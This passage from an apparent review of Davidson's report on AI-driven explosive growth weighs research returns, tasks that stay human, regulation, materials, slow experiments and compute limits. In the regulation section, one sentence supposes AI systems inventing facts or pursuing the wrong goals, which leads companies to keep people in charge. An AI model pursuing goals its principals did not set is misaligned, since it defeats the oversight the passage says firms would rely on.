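This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on an estimate of φ. But it assumes that the research needed to automate production succeeds before growth fades. In the example above, most of the extra progress comes in the first few years. Designing a robot that can repair plumbing might take longer than that, and building millions of them would take longer still. The reply also doesn't apply to work that customers want a person to do, however capable machines become. So it answers the objection about research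 returns only if there is also an answer to the objection that some tasks will remain human.

Davidson also pointed out that φ differs between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimated it at 0.8 for a measure of computer hardware performance, and data from a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu gave 0.85 for a measure of machine-learning software. At 0.8, research effort that grew by 7% a year would sustain 35% yearly improvement in hardware. These two fields matter more than most because they determine how many AI systems a given amount of money can buy. If φ is above 0 in both, the number of AI systems could grow at an accelerating rate, and those systems could then do enough research in other fields to overcome the low φ there.

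He described this route with a toy model and didn't claim it was likely. The two estimates show that the economy-wide figure of −2.1 can't settle the question by itself, but they don't show that fast progress in computing would spread to the rest of the economy. Computers have already improved enormously without accelerating total growth. Davidson would answer that people still had to do most of the work. That's a fair reply, but it means this argument also depends on how much work AI can take over.

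Finally, some papers find an economy-wide φ above 0, and φ might rise in future, perhaps because AI makes research more productive. He cited a 2019 paper by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues that describes how this could happen. But returns could also get worse, so the possibility of change makes the outcome more uncertain without favoring faster growth.

### Whether falling returns ended the historical acceleration

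A related objection is that growth may have stopped accelerating because research became much harder in the 20th century. Davidson attributed the change to the demographic transition instead. If the objection is right, AI that reversed the effect of the demographic transition wouldn't necessarily restart the acceleration.

Davidson examined this using several growth models. The results suggested that growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if population had continued to rise with output, even with research returns as poor as Bloom and colleagues found. They also suggested that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if returns had been much better.

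The second result holds because, once the number of researchers no longer depends on output, growth can accelerate by itself only if φ is above 1. It would therefore have stopped accelerating whether φ was 0.5 or −2.1.

The first result depends more on the details. In a simple model of a farming economy, population rises with output and land is the only fixed input. If land accounts for 20% of production, population grows 5% for each 1% improvement in technology, which is more than the 3.1% that steady progress needs when φ is −2.1. If land accounts for a third, population grows only 3%, and growth slowly fades. An economy that had moved from farms to factories would depend less on land, which helps Davidson's case for the 20th century, though the margin is not large.

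He thought it reasonable to be uncertain about why the acceleration ended. Even if falling returns were responsible, he added, returns might improve again, because technology may alternate between periods when progress is hard and periods when one advance quickly leads to many more. This argument leaves explosive growth possible, but it is much weaker than his main argument, in which AI removes a known cause of the slowdown.

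### What later research adds

Work since 2021 strengthens Davidson's argument about full automation. It gives less support to the idea that automating research alone would be enough, and it raises doubts about how quickly growth would accelerate.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not produce it alone. This agrees with Davidson's view that his reply about production was the most convincing.

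He has since developed the argument about hardware and software with co-authors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several fields of research, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome falling returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

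If that is right, the economy needs far less automation outside software than the table above suggests. The requirement is lower because the paper lets fast-improving fields raise productivity elsewhere, which a single value of φ for the whole economy leaves out. But the six-year figure depends on AI trends continuing under very different conditions. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, so the result depends heavily on the speed of automation. The paper is also not an independent check on the 2021 report, since Korinek reviewed that report and co-wrote the paper.

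*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organization Forethought, gives rough probabilities that different feedback loops would each be enough to sustain accelerating AI progress. They are about 50% for AI that improves software, 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that increases chip production. These are judgments based on qualitative arguments, but the ordering makes sense because producing more chips adds to research effort directly, even if no one finds a new idea.

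The most detailed attempt to measure the software loop is less favorable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
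2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
3. how much better algorithms add to the capability of AI.

The first quantity is the ratio of growth in technology to growth in research effort, which is 1/(1 − φ) in this equation. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that both grow roughly threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1 and implies that φ is about 0. Besiroglu's 0.85 would give a ratio of almost 7. The two figures don't directly contradict each other because they use different measures of progress, but the newer one, from Cunningham and colleagues, makes the argument from software look considerably weaker.

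For the third quantity, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Based on past models, this quantity is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They had almost no direct evidence on the actual increase, so they estimated it from a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic, whose engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a recent Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than the company's model of February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true gain is probably lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers' figure is probably too high.

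However, the result is sensitive to the first quantity. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Another estimate, 2.5-fold, would raise the threshold to about 18%. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In a note on the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

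The calibration also describes AI that helps human researchers, whereas Davidson's claim was about AI that could replace them. It is therefore good evidence that the software loop was not yet sustaining itself, but weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. The authors think the contribution of each extra point is rising. They also warn that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, so AI progress could accelerate without the economy doing the same.

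AI's contribution may not keep rising. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI system that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. If so, early gains would overstate what AI can do once those are gone, and estimates of φ from human research wouldn't show how quickly AI uses them up.

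Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar point about research in general. In his model, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks hold the work back. X in Davidson's equation combines all three into a single quantity of research effort.

Treating research effort as a single quantity also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. On the standard assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Running more copies of an AI system increases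 only the amount of work.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes growth models in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Some research has to happen in sequence, because one result determines what to try next, so adding even very capable researchers may help less as their number grows. This challenges the central step in Davidson's reply, that a rapidly growing stock of machines makes up for falling returns.

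In an extreme case, machines would still produce all the goods, as in the first table, but adding more of them would do nothing for research. Technology would then take about 190 years to double instead of 36. Growth would still rise, because better technology makes capital grow faster, but far too slowly to pass 30% this century from the same starting point. The real effect should be much smaller, since many experiments can run side by side. Epoch AI's article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, probably after a delay.

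## The objection that some tasks stay human and demand runs out

The best replies to the problem of falling research returns assumed that machines would eventually produce goods as well as ideas. But machines might never learn some task that the rest of the economy depends on, or customers might still prefer a person to do it even if machines could. Either way, the need for human workers would limit how fast the economy could grow. Davidson discussed the first possibility under the heading "Automation limits". His report has no objection headed "demand", but it discusses what people will want in several places.

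### Why past automation did not speed growth up

Machines have taken over a lot of work since 1900, yet growth in the richest countries has not risen. Davidson explained this with the example of a cheese sandwich, which requires making the bread, making the cheese and putting the two together. If machines speed up the first two steps a hundredfold but a person still does the third, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person assembles them. This limit depends on tastes as well as technology, since people happy to eat the bread and cheese separately wouldn't need the third step.

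He explained the decline of farming in the same way. Once machines had made food cheap, people in rich countries had plenty of it and valued extra food much less, so agriculture's share of the economy shrank. A 4% rise in farming productivity adds about 2% to total output when farming makes up half of the economy, but less than 0.1% when it makes up 2%.

Computers show a similar pattern. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

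They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, total factor productivity in American businesses would have grown 87% less by 2023. This fits Davidson's account, in which a newly automated task improves quickly but matters less as it gets cheaper, so growth stays level only if more tasks keep being automated.

The 87% figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

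### How a small human share limits growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled this process in a 2017 paper. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. When automated goods become cheaper, people buy more of them, but the share of spending that goes to these goods still falls. Spending moves toward the tasks that people still do, and total growth approaches the rate at which those tasks improve.

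For example, suppose people spend a share h of their income on tasks that only humans do. Human output stays at 1. Automated output, a, also starts at 1 but grows by 50% a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / ((1 − h)/a + h).

If h is 5%, output after one year is 1 / (0.95/1.5 + 0.05), or 1.46, so growth is 46%. Growth is still 31% in the sixth year but falls to 26% in the seventh. By then machines produce 17 times as much as at the start, but total output is only 9.5 times as large, and human tasks take 47% of spending. However productive the machines become, output can never exceed 1/h, or 20 times its starting level.

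The table also gives results for an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use.

| Human share at the start | Maximum rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Years above 30% growth | Maximum rise in output, elasticity 0.3 | Years above 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 6 | 3.6-fold | 2 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10 | 7-fold | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 16 | 19-fold | 7 |

All six cases meet the main text's definition of explosive growth, but only one passes Appendix G's test, which requires growth above 30% for more than ten years. At an elasticity of 0.5, the case with a 0.1% human share passes, the 1% case just misses, and the 5% case fails because growth stays above 30% for only six years. (The 5% case would be borderline if the test used average growth, which is 31% over the first ten years.) At an elasticity of 0.3, all three cases fail.

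Faster machines would not necessarily make a decade of 30% annual growth possible. Such growth would multiply income by almost 14. The maximum rise is that large only if the human share at the start is below about 7% when the elasticity is 0.5, or below about 0.2% when it is 0.3. These limits assume that machines take over no further tasks and that human output stays the same. If displaced workers retrained and tripled the number of human carers, for instance, the maximum at an elasticity of 0.5 would triple too.

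A lot depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labor, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the figure for tasks must be lower, because the studies also include cases where firms hand a task from workers to machines. This argument is reasonable for the economy of the past, but it is less clear that the same value would hold after firms had spent decades redesigning their products and methods around AI.

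Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does everything a remote worker can do with a computer, at unlimited speed. They assume this work accounts for a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18% if the elasticity is 0.3, or by 50% if it is 0.5. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the former office workers who could move into those jobs and any robots the AI might design. It is therefore better read as an estimate of the first effect of such AI than as a forecast.

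### Whether machines could take over the remaining tasks

Davidson thought that any answer to whether some essential task would remain impossible to automate was speculative, but he gave reasons to doubt that one would. Humans may have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks. Machines that matched all of them would learn any new job as quickly as people do. If only a few tasks were left, AI systems could also put enormous effort into automating them.

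Firms could also redesign work so that nobody needs the missing task. In the sandwich example, a firm that couldn't automate assembly might sell a loaf with the cheese already baked into it. Firms would have a strong incentive to find such substitutes. But some tasks are hard to design around because they involve choosing what to do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

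Machines may also be able to do a task long before it pays to use them. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on a chapter about work after AI, cites a study of jobs that computer vision can already do. The study estimated that employing people for some of this work would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Davidson's AI robot scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the machines are cheaper than people.

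Davidson's other reply was that growth can accelerate even if automation is never complete. The share of tasks that machines do might rise from zero to 50% in the first year, 80% in the second and 95% in the third, which means machines would take over half of the remaining tasks, then 60%, then 75%. Every task would eventually be automated, though at any given time some would remain. Davidson thought this was perhaps as plausible as the steadier pattern that Aghion, Jones and Jones preferred, in which machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

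The reply is correct, and explosive growth may not need the fraction to rise. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly the yearly rate of automation divided by 0.7. For 30% growth, machines would have to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks each year. After ten years, people would still do about a sixth of the tasks they did at the start, so a decade of explosive growth doesn't require automating every task.

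But a sixth a year is about ten times the historical rate, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.7%. The economy would also have to build machines fast enough to do the work. And as in Nordhaus's model, growth could keep accelerating only if technology also improved.

### If people prefer human workers

Davidson named carers, athletes and priests as workers whom people may want to be human, even if machines could do the work well and cheaply. He gave two reasons for thinking that this preference would not prevent explosive growth.

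The first reply was that tastes differ. If just one group had no preference for human workers, its economy could grow explosively and eventually make up most of world output. Suppose this group starts with 1% of world output and grows by 40% a year while everyone else grows by 2%. At fixed prices, world growth would pass 30% after about 18 years, when the group produced three-quarters of the total. If it started with 0.1%, this would take about 25 years. So the reply can work, but with a delay of decades, which matters if capable AI arrives late in the century.

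It also depends on a group that could grow on its own. Such a group would need land, energy, factories and a willingness to reinvest most of its income, and the majority would have to let it expand. A country might meet these conditions, but scattered individuals with unusual tastes, such as not minding a robot nurse, would not, because they would still be customers in the wider economy.

Falling prices also make the claim that one group would be enough much weaker than it first seems. Suppose automated output rises tenfold everywhere, but the majority still wants human services, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Automated goods then fall to a hundredth of their former price relative to those services, so ten times as many goods are worth a tenth as much. Members of the group can consume ten times more than before, yet their share of GWP at market prices shrinks.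 To raise world growth, the group has to expand faster than the value of its products falls. Korinek's two islands, where a booming AI economy barely affects the measured output of a human one, raise a similar difficulty.

Davidson's second reason was that the model has an implausible consequence. The share of output spent on human work would approach 100%, and the share spent on everything else would approach zero. He doubted that all countries would let the share spent on military technology and control of resources fall this far, because they would lose power to any rival that kept spending. If people always spent a large enough fixed share of output on automated tasks, growth could be explosive.

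In the example where automated output grows by 50% a year, total growth reaches 30% only if automated tasks keep about 65% of spending. If they keep 10%, total growth is about 4%. Rivalry between countries is a good reason to expect automated tasks to keep some share of spending, but countries now spend far less than 65% of their output on defense. So this reply also fails, unless people want many other automated goods as well.

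### What later work says about human services

Restrepo (2025) gives a better reply in *We Won't be Missed*, the chapter that Thompson and colleagues discuss. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, can stay fixed while everything else grows. If the jobs people want humans to do are mostly supplementary, that preference doesn't hold back growth.

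Restrepo also doubts that the preference is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. Thompson and colleagues answer that it doesn't work for sport, which gets its value from human struggle and achievement. But they add that growth may not depend on automating sport, because it's enough for machines to do some set of tasks that can raise output without limit by itself.

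The disagreement is therefore about whether human services are bottlenecks, and Restrepo assumes an answer when he sorts jobs into the two groups. He calls his examples illustrative and says the boundary depends on future preferences. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education, a shift Restrepo's model leaves out. If this continues, services that look supplementary now could later make up most spending.

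In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls toward zero, but if some essential tasks remain human, it eventually rises toward 100%. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of American business income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. The increase slightly favors Restrepo's view, though many things other than automation could have caused it, and a temporary rise is compatible with either view.

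Restrepo also says that his model doesn't produce an infinite explosion, but it could still produce growth of 30% a year. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing resources, or faster if machines also do research. If they do, and research returns are as poor as Bloom and colleagues estimated, output grows about 1.3 times as fast as computing resources, which would then have to grow by about 23% a year for output to grow by 30%. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power grew by about 29% a year from 1980 to 2007. He assumes that this growth continues, and for physical work his "computing resources" have to include energy. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing so easily, because improvements in chips have slowed.

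### If people have enough

Davidson's explanation of agriculture raises the possibility that people will one day have enough of everything machines can make. He doesn't discuss this directly in his report. He comes closest in a list of reasons why 30% growth may be possible, where he says that individuals can adjust to becoming 30% richer each year and still want more.

That is true of people who get rich today, but they are a poor guide to a world where everyone gets rich. Much of what they buy is other people's time, or what economists call positional goods, which are valuable because others don't have them. If everyone's income rises 14-fold, everyone can have a larger house, but they can't all have the best view in the city.

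The worry about satiation has better answers. People had enough food long ago, and total output kept growing because they found other things to buy. GWP also counts investment, so an owner who wants no more consumer goods can still pay for more data centers. People could also work less as they got richer without reducing output, as long as machines did the work. Satiation with automated goods is a serious obstacle mainly if people next want human services, and then the question is again whether those services are bottlenecks.

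In his blog post, Davidson also listed the possibility that society would choose slow, sustainable growth even if AI made faster growth possible. He did not answer this point separately. The idea that one group is enough would apply here too, and is more convincing, since a country that chose faster growth would already have its own land, industry and government. But the slower countries might use treaties, trade or force to restrain that country.

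### When a task reaches a physical limit

A task done by machines could also limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones considered an economy in which machines do everything but a physical limit stops them from getting any better at some essential task. Davidson called such tasks "Baumol tasks", after the economist William Baumol, who studied how slowly improving sectors come to dominate an economy.

This is a less serious problem than a task that needs people, because society can build more machines. If machines can only do a task at a certain speed, twice as many machines still do twice as much of it. With technology stuck at its maximum, A_max, the economy can keep growing at the rate of reinvestment minus wear,

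s × A_max − δ.

Davidson said this rate could be very high, but it depends on the limit to A. In the earlier example (s = 25%, δ = 5% and A starting at 0.4), growth reaches 30% a year only if A can rise to 1.4, 3.5 times its starting level. If the limit were 0.8, growth would rise no higher than 15% a year.

He also argued that the limit is probably far away. The economy contains a huge number of tasks, and if essential ones often ran into physical limits, at least one should have stopped productivity growth by now. This is reasonable evidence against a nearby limit. But such a limit might take effect gradually, as spending slowly moved toward the task that had stopped improving. That would look much like the slowdown in rich countries over the past 20 years.

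### Why the objection was only partially convincing

Davidson called it plausible that AI could make very impressive progress without causing explosive growth, because a few tasks that still needed humans might hold growth back. But he didn't think this ruled out explosive growth, since machines might eventually do every task, take over the remaining ones at an increasing pace, or raise growth a great deal before the human tasks became a large part of the economy.

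The last of these is the easiest to accept, and the worked example supports it. Even if people eventually spend most of their money on human carers, there can be years in which they spend little on them and everything else grows very fast. But this only makes a burst of growth plausible. Whether it lasts more than ten years depends on the human share and the elasticity, which he did not estimate.

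He also noted, crediting Trammell and Korinek, that adding a new task to the model can only reduce output, because every task is essential. Real economies gain from new kinds of work and new products, so the model may exaggerate how much a single task can hold back output. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as plowing with a tractor instead of an ox. This is simpler, but it still leaves out the value of products that meet a new want.

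### How quickly weak links might disappear

Jones and Tonetti call the slowly improving tasks "weak links" and simulate growth as machines take them over. In one simulation, automation continues at its historical pace across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In the other, machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, reaches almost 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

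In the slow version, it makes almost no difference over the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. This suggests that growth by 2100 depends less on whether some task will always stay human, as Davidson asks, than on how quickly machines take over the others.

The fast version is an economist's model in which weak links strongly limit growth, yet it still produces explosive growth well before 2100. Its starting growth rate of 4.2% is too high, at about twice the current American rate. But its pace of automation may be too slow, because it comes from data on the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, before AI could do much office work. The paper is a preliminary draft.

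Critics mostly attack this assumption about speed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. The post gives their fastest case as 13% growth by 2040, but the figure in the March 2026 draft is almost 10%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to weak links. Data on past automation can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether AI will take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

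## The objection from regulation, experiments and scarce materials

Economic growth might stay below 30% a year even if machines could do every job more cheaply than people and customers didn't mind, because mines take years to open, medical trials take years to finish and governments can restrict AI. Growth models leave out most limits of this kind, so they can't show whether such a limit would hold growth down.

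Davidson treated seven such limits as a single objection and gave five short replies. The table pairs each limit with the most directly relevant reply.

| Limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Regulation of AI | People will have huge incentives to remove limits, and one willing country is enough |
| Extracting and transporting materials | Large economies have already grown by about 10% a year |
| Physical experiments | AI workers could run much faster than people |
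| Time for people to adjust | People already run companies that grow by 30% a year, and can get used to becoming 30% richer each year |
| Limits on how fast complex systems can grow | Some biological populations grow much faster |
| Limits to how advanced technology can become | None directly |
| Limits nobody has foreseen | None directly |

In his blog post, Davidson called an unanticipated bottleneck "one of the strongest objections to explosive growth", and gave raw materials and slow experiments as examples. But in the report he wrote that he had spent "very little time thinking about this issue". Appendix A analyzes 14 other objections, including two that he found unconvincing, but of these seven limits it examines only the ceiling on technology. In his final estimate, he still put a 25% probability on some bottleneck preventing explosive growth when AI would otherwise cause it.

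### Regulation and the one willing country

The reply about incentives works best against the objection from regulation. Suppose a country with 5% of world output allows unrestricted use of AI and grows by 40% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World growth starts at just under 5% and reaches 30% after about 13 years, when the country produces nearly three-quarters of world output.

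By then the country's economy is about 80 times its original size and produces four times as much as the whole world did at the start. It needs land, energy and minerals on that scale, and if it imports its chips, other countries can slow its growth by refusing to sell them. The reply therefore answers the objection from regulation but makes the objection from scarce materials harder to answer.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* describes three ways governments could slow AI down: restricting large training runs, the computations that produce AI models; forbidding AI to work without human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals; or using intellectual property law to keep developers from training on certain data. To prevent explosive growth, many governments would have to keep such restrictions in force for decades, even though each could gain wealth and military power by dropping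 them.

The paper supports this argument with an example from the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took out workers, machines and plans from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about whether countries will restrict a technology at home, where voters may worry about their jobs or safety. Even temporary regulation could prevent explosive growth by 2100, since a 30-year delay would be enough if capable AI arrived in the 2070s.

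Restrictions on training runs also tend to weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. However, the restrictions might also slow that improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. After ten years at the 2.5-fold rate, a model with the same capability would need about 1/9,500 of the original computing power, compared with about 1/58 if a ban on large models left only the 1.5-fold rate. At the slower rate, governments would have much longer before they had to monitor ordinary computers.

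A requirement for human supervision could prevent explosive growth without stopping anyone from developing AI, because some tasks would still need a person whatever machines could do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* includes a model in which a quarter of tasks still need a person and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-third. Even if machines did the other tasks without limit and all workers moved to the remaining ones, output could rise only eightfold, whereas ten years of 30% growth would raise it almost 14-fold. The paper treats both the quarter and the one-third as rather pessimistic values.

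The same problem could arise without a law. If AI systems sometimes invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, companies may keep people in charge of important decisions to protect themselves. An accident could also persuade governments to impose rules they had rejected. Cunningham and colleagues warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow the deployment of AI even after it can accelerate its own progress.

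### Materials, power and chips

China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and Davidson pointed out that explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be only about three times as fast. He acknowledged that China was catching up with richer countries. That matters for materials as well as technology, because China could buy ore, oil and machinery from a world economy much larger than its own, whereas a world economy growing by 30% a year would have no outside supplier. The difference in growth rates also compounds, so ten years at 9.5% multiply output by about 2.5, compared with almost 14 at 30%.

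The Earth seems to have enough land and energy for explosive growth. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, it could therefore grow about 67-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

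A particular mineral might be scarcer. The earlier calculation suggests that if machines do all the work and the research returns parameter φ is −2.1, growth still accelerates as long as inputs that can't expand account for less than about 32% of production. Raw materials account for much less than that today. But if nothing else can replace them, their share will rise as everything else becomes cheaper, as it does for tasks that only people can do.

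These figures describe how much the Earth contains. They don't show how quickly anyone can build the mines, power plants and factories to use it, and construction time alone could keep growth below 30%. For illustration, suppose an economy reinvests enough to grow by 40% a year if new machines start working a year after people pay for them. If the machines take n years instead, and nothing wears out, output grows each year by a factor x that solves

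xⁿ − xⁿ⁻¹ = 0.4.

Growth falls to 31% with a two-year wait and 22% with a four-year wait, even though the economy hasn't run out of anything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* found that delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly, but its calculation lets part of each investment start working immediately. That assumption is reasonable for computers in an existing building, but less so for a new power plant.

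AI workers could shorten construction times, and power plants may not always take years to build. But the example shows that the speed of building matters as much as the supply of materials, and China's 10% growth is little evidence of how far that speed can rise.

Computing hardware is the most encouraging case. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better chips also lower the price of computation. In 2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimated that this price halves about every two and a half years, so the same budget buys about 32% more computing power each year.

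The AI workforce would still need a great deal more hardware. The same paper estimated that if each AI worker needed as much computation as a human brain, all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million of them, fewer than the number of people who work in the United States. The estimate is now three years old and depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain's computation, but it shows why a program able to do any job would not immediately provide billions of workers.

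Chip supply also can't keep growing at its current rate for long without help from the rest of the economy. If spending on AI hardware started at 0.5% of world output and doubled every year while output grew by 3% a year, it would take up the entire economy within about eight years. Cunningham and colleagues name electric power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future computing power. Today's chip boom is therefore good evidence that one small industry can grow much faster than 30% a year, but it doesn't show that all its suppliers could do the same.

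### Experiments that nobody can hurry

AI workers may think much faster than people, but they would still have to wait for experiments that depend on slow processes such as cell division. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of work and two years of waiting for results. If AI does the work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. Even if AI does the work instantly, the project still takes two years, so it can speed up at most fivefold.

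Suppose all technological progress depended on such projects, done one after another. If waiting takes up a fifth of each project, speeding up the rest could raise growth from 3% a year to at most 15%. To reach 30%, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to a tenth of the project's original length.

Running experiments in parallel can shorten the wait when researchers know in advance what they want to test. If the two years of waiting consist of eight three-month experiments, running them all at once reduces the wait to three months and raises the maximum speed-up to 40-fold. If each result determines the next experiment, researchers would have to run every experiment they might need at once to get the same speed-up. With two possible results each time, they would need 255 experiments instead of eight.

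Parallel work therefore saves time but requires more laboratories and materials. AI that predicts results well could reduce that need by ruling out most of the 255 experiments. But neither better prediction nor more laboratories can shorten an experiment that has to take a long time. A drug trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless doctors accept an earlier sign that the drug works.

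The fivefold limit applies to one project, and an economy with plenty of AI researchers could run many more projects at once. Some fields, such as mathematics, also involve little waiting because researchers rarely need a laboratory. Since not every field has to speed up, slow experiments are a serious obstacle mainly if progress in other fields soon depends on their results.

### Computing power for AI experiments

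AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, because they test many ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. If AI greatly increased the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might be unable to test their ideas.

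Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how these AI developers changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. Any value above 1 means enough extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully.

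However, researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the models they hope to improve. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of computing power, the estimated elasticity was about zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more computing power.

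If researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, hiring 100 times as many researchers increases research effort about 35-fold under the elasticity estimate of 2.58, and not at all under the estimate of zero. Whitfill and Wu also show that, with a fixed number of chips and an elasticity below 1, AI progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. They find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to make progress accelerate.

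The data are too poor to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, at every company and in every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training that year, though the two sources may define research differently. The elasticity wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but a ratio that changed over time could affect both estimates, especially the one near zero.

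Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI progress, but leaves this possibility out of its model, so the model can't rule it out.

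AI systems that do research might make the shortage worse, since they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may still have been small, but the company was giving up some experiments to get more AI labor.

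A shortage of experiments is a bigger problem for the idea that AI progress could accelerate through better software alone than for explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu held the number of chips fixed, but an economy with very capable AI could build more of them. How much the shortage delays growth would then depend on how quickly the economy could build chips and power plants.

### Human adjustment and complex systems

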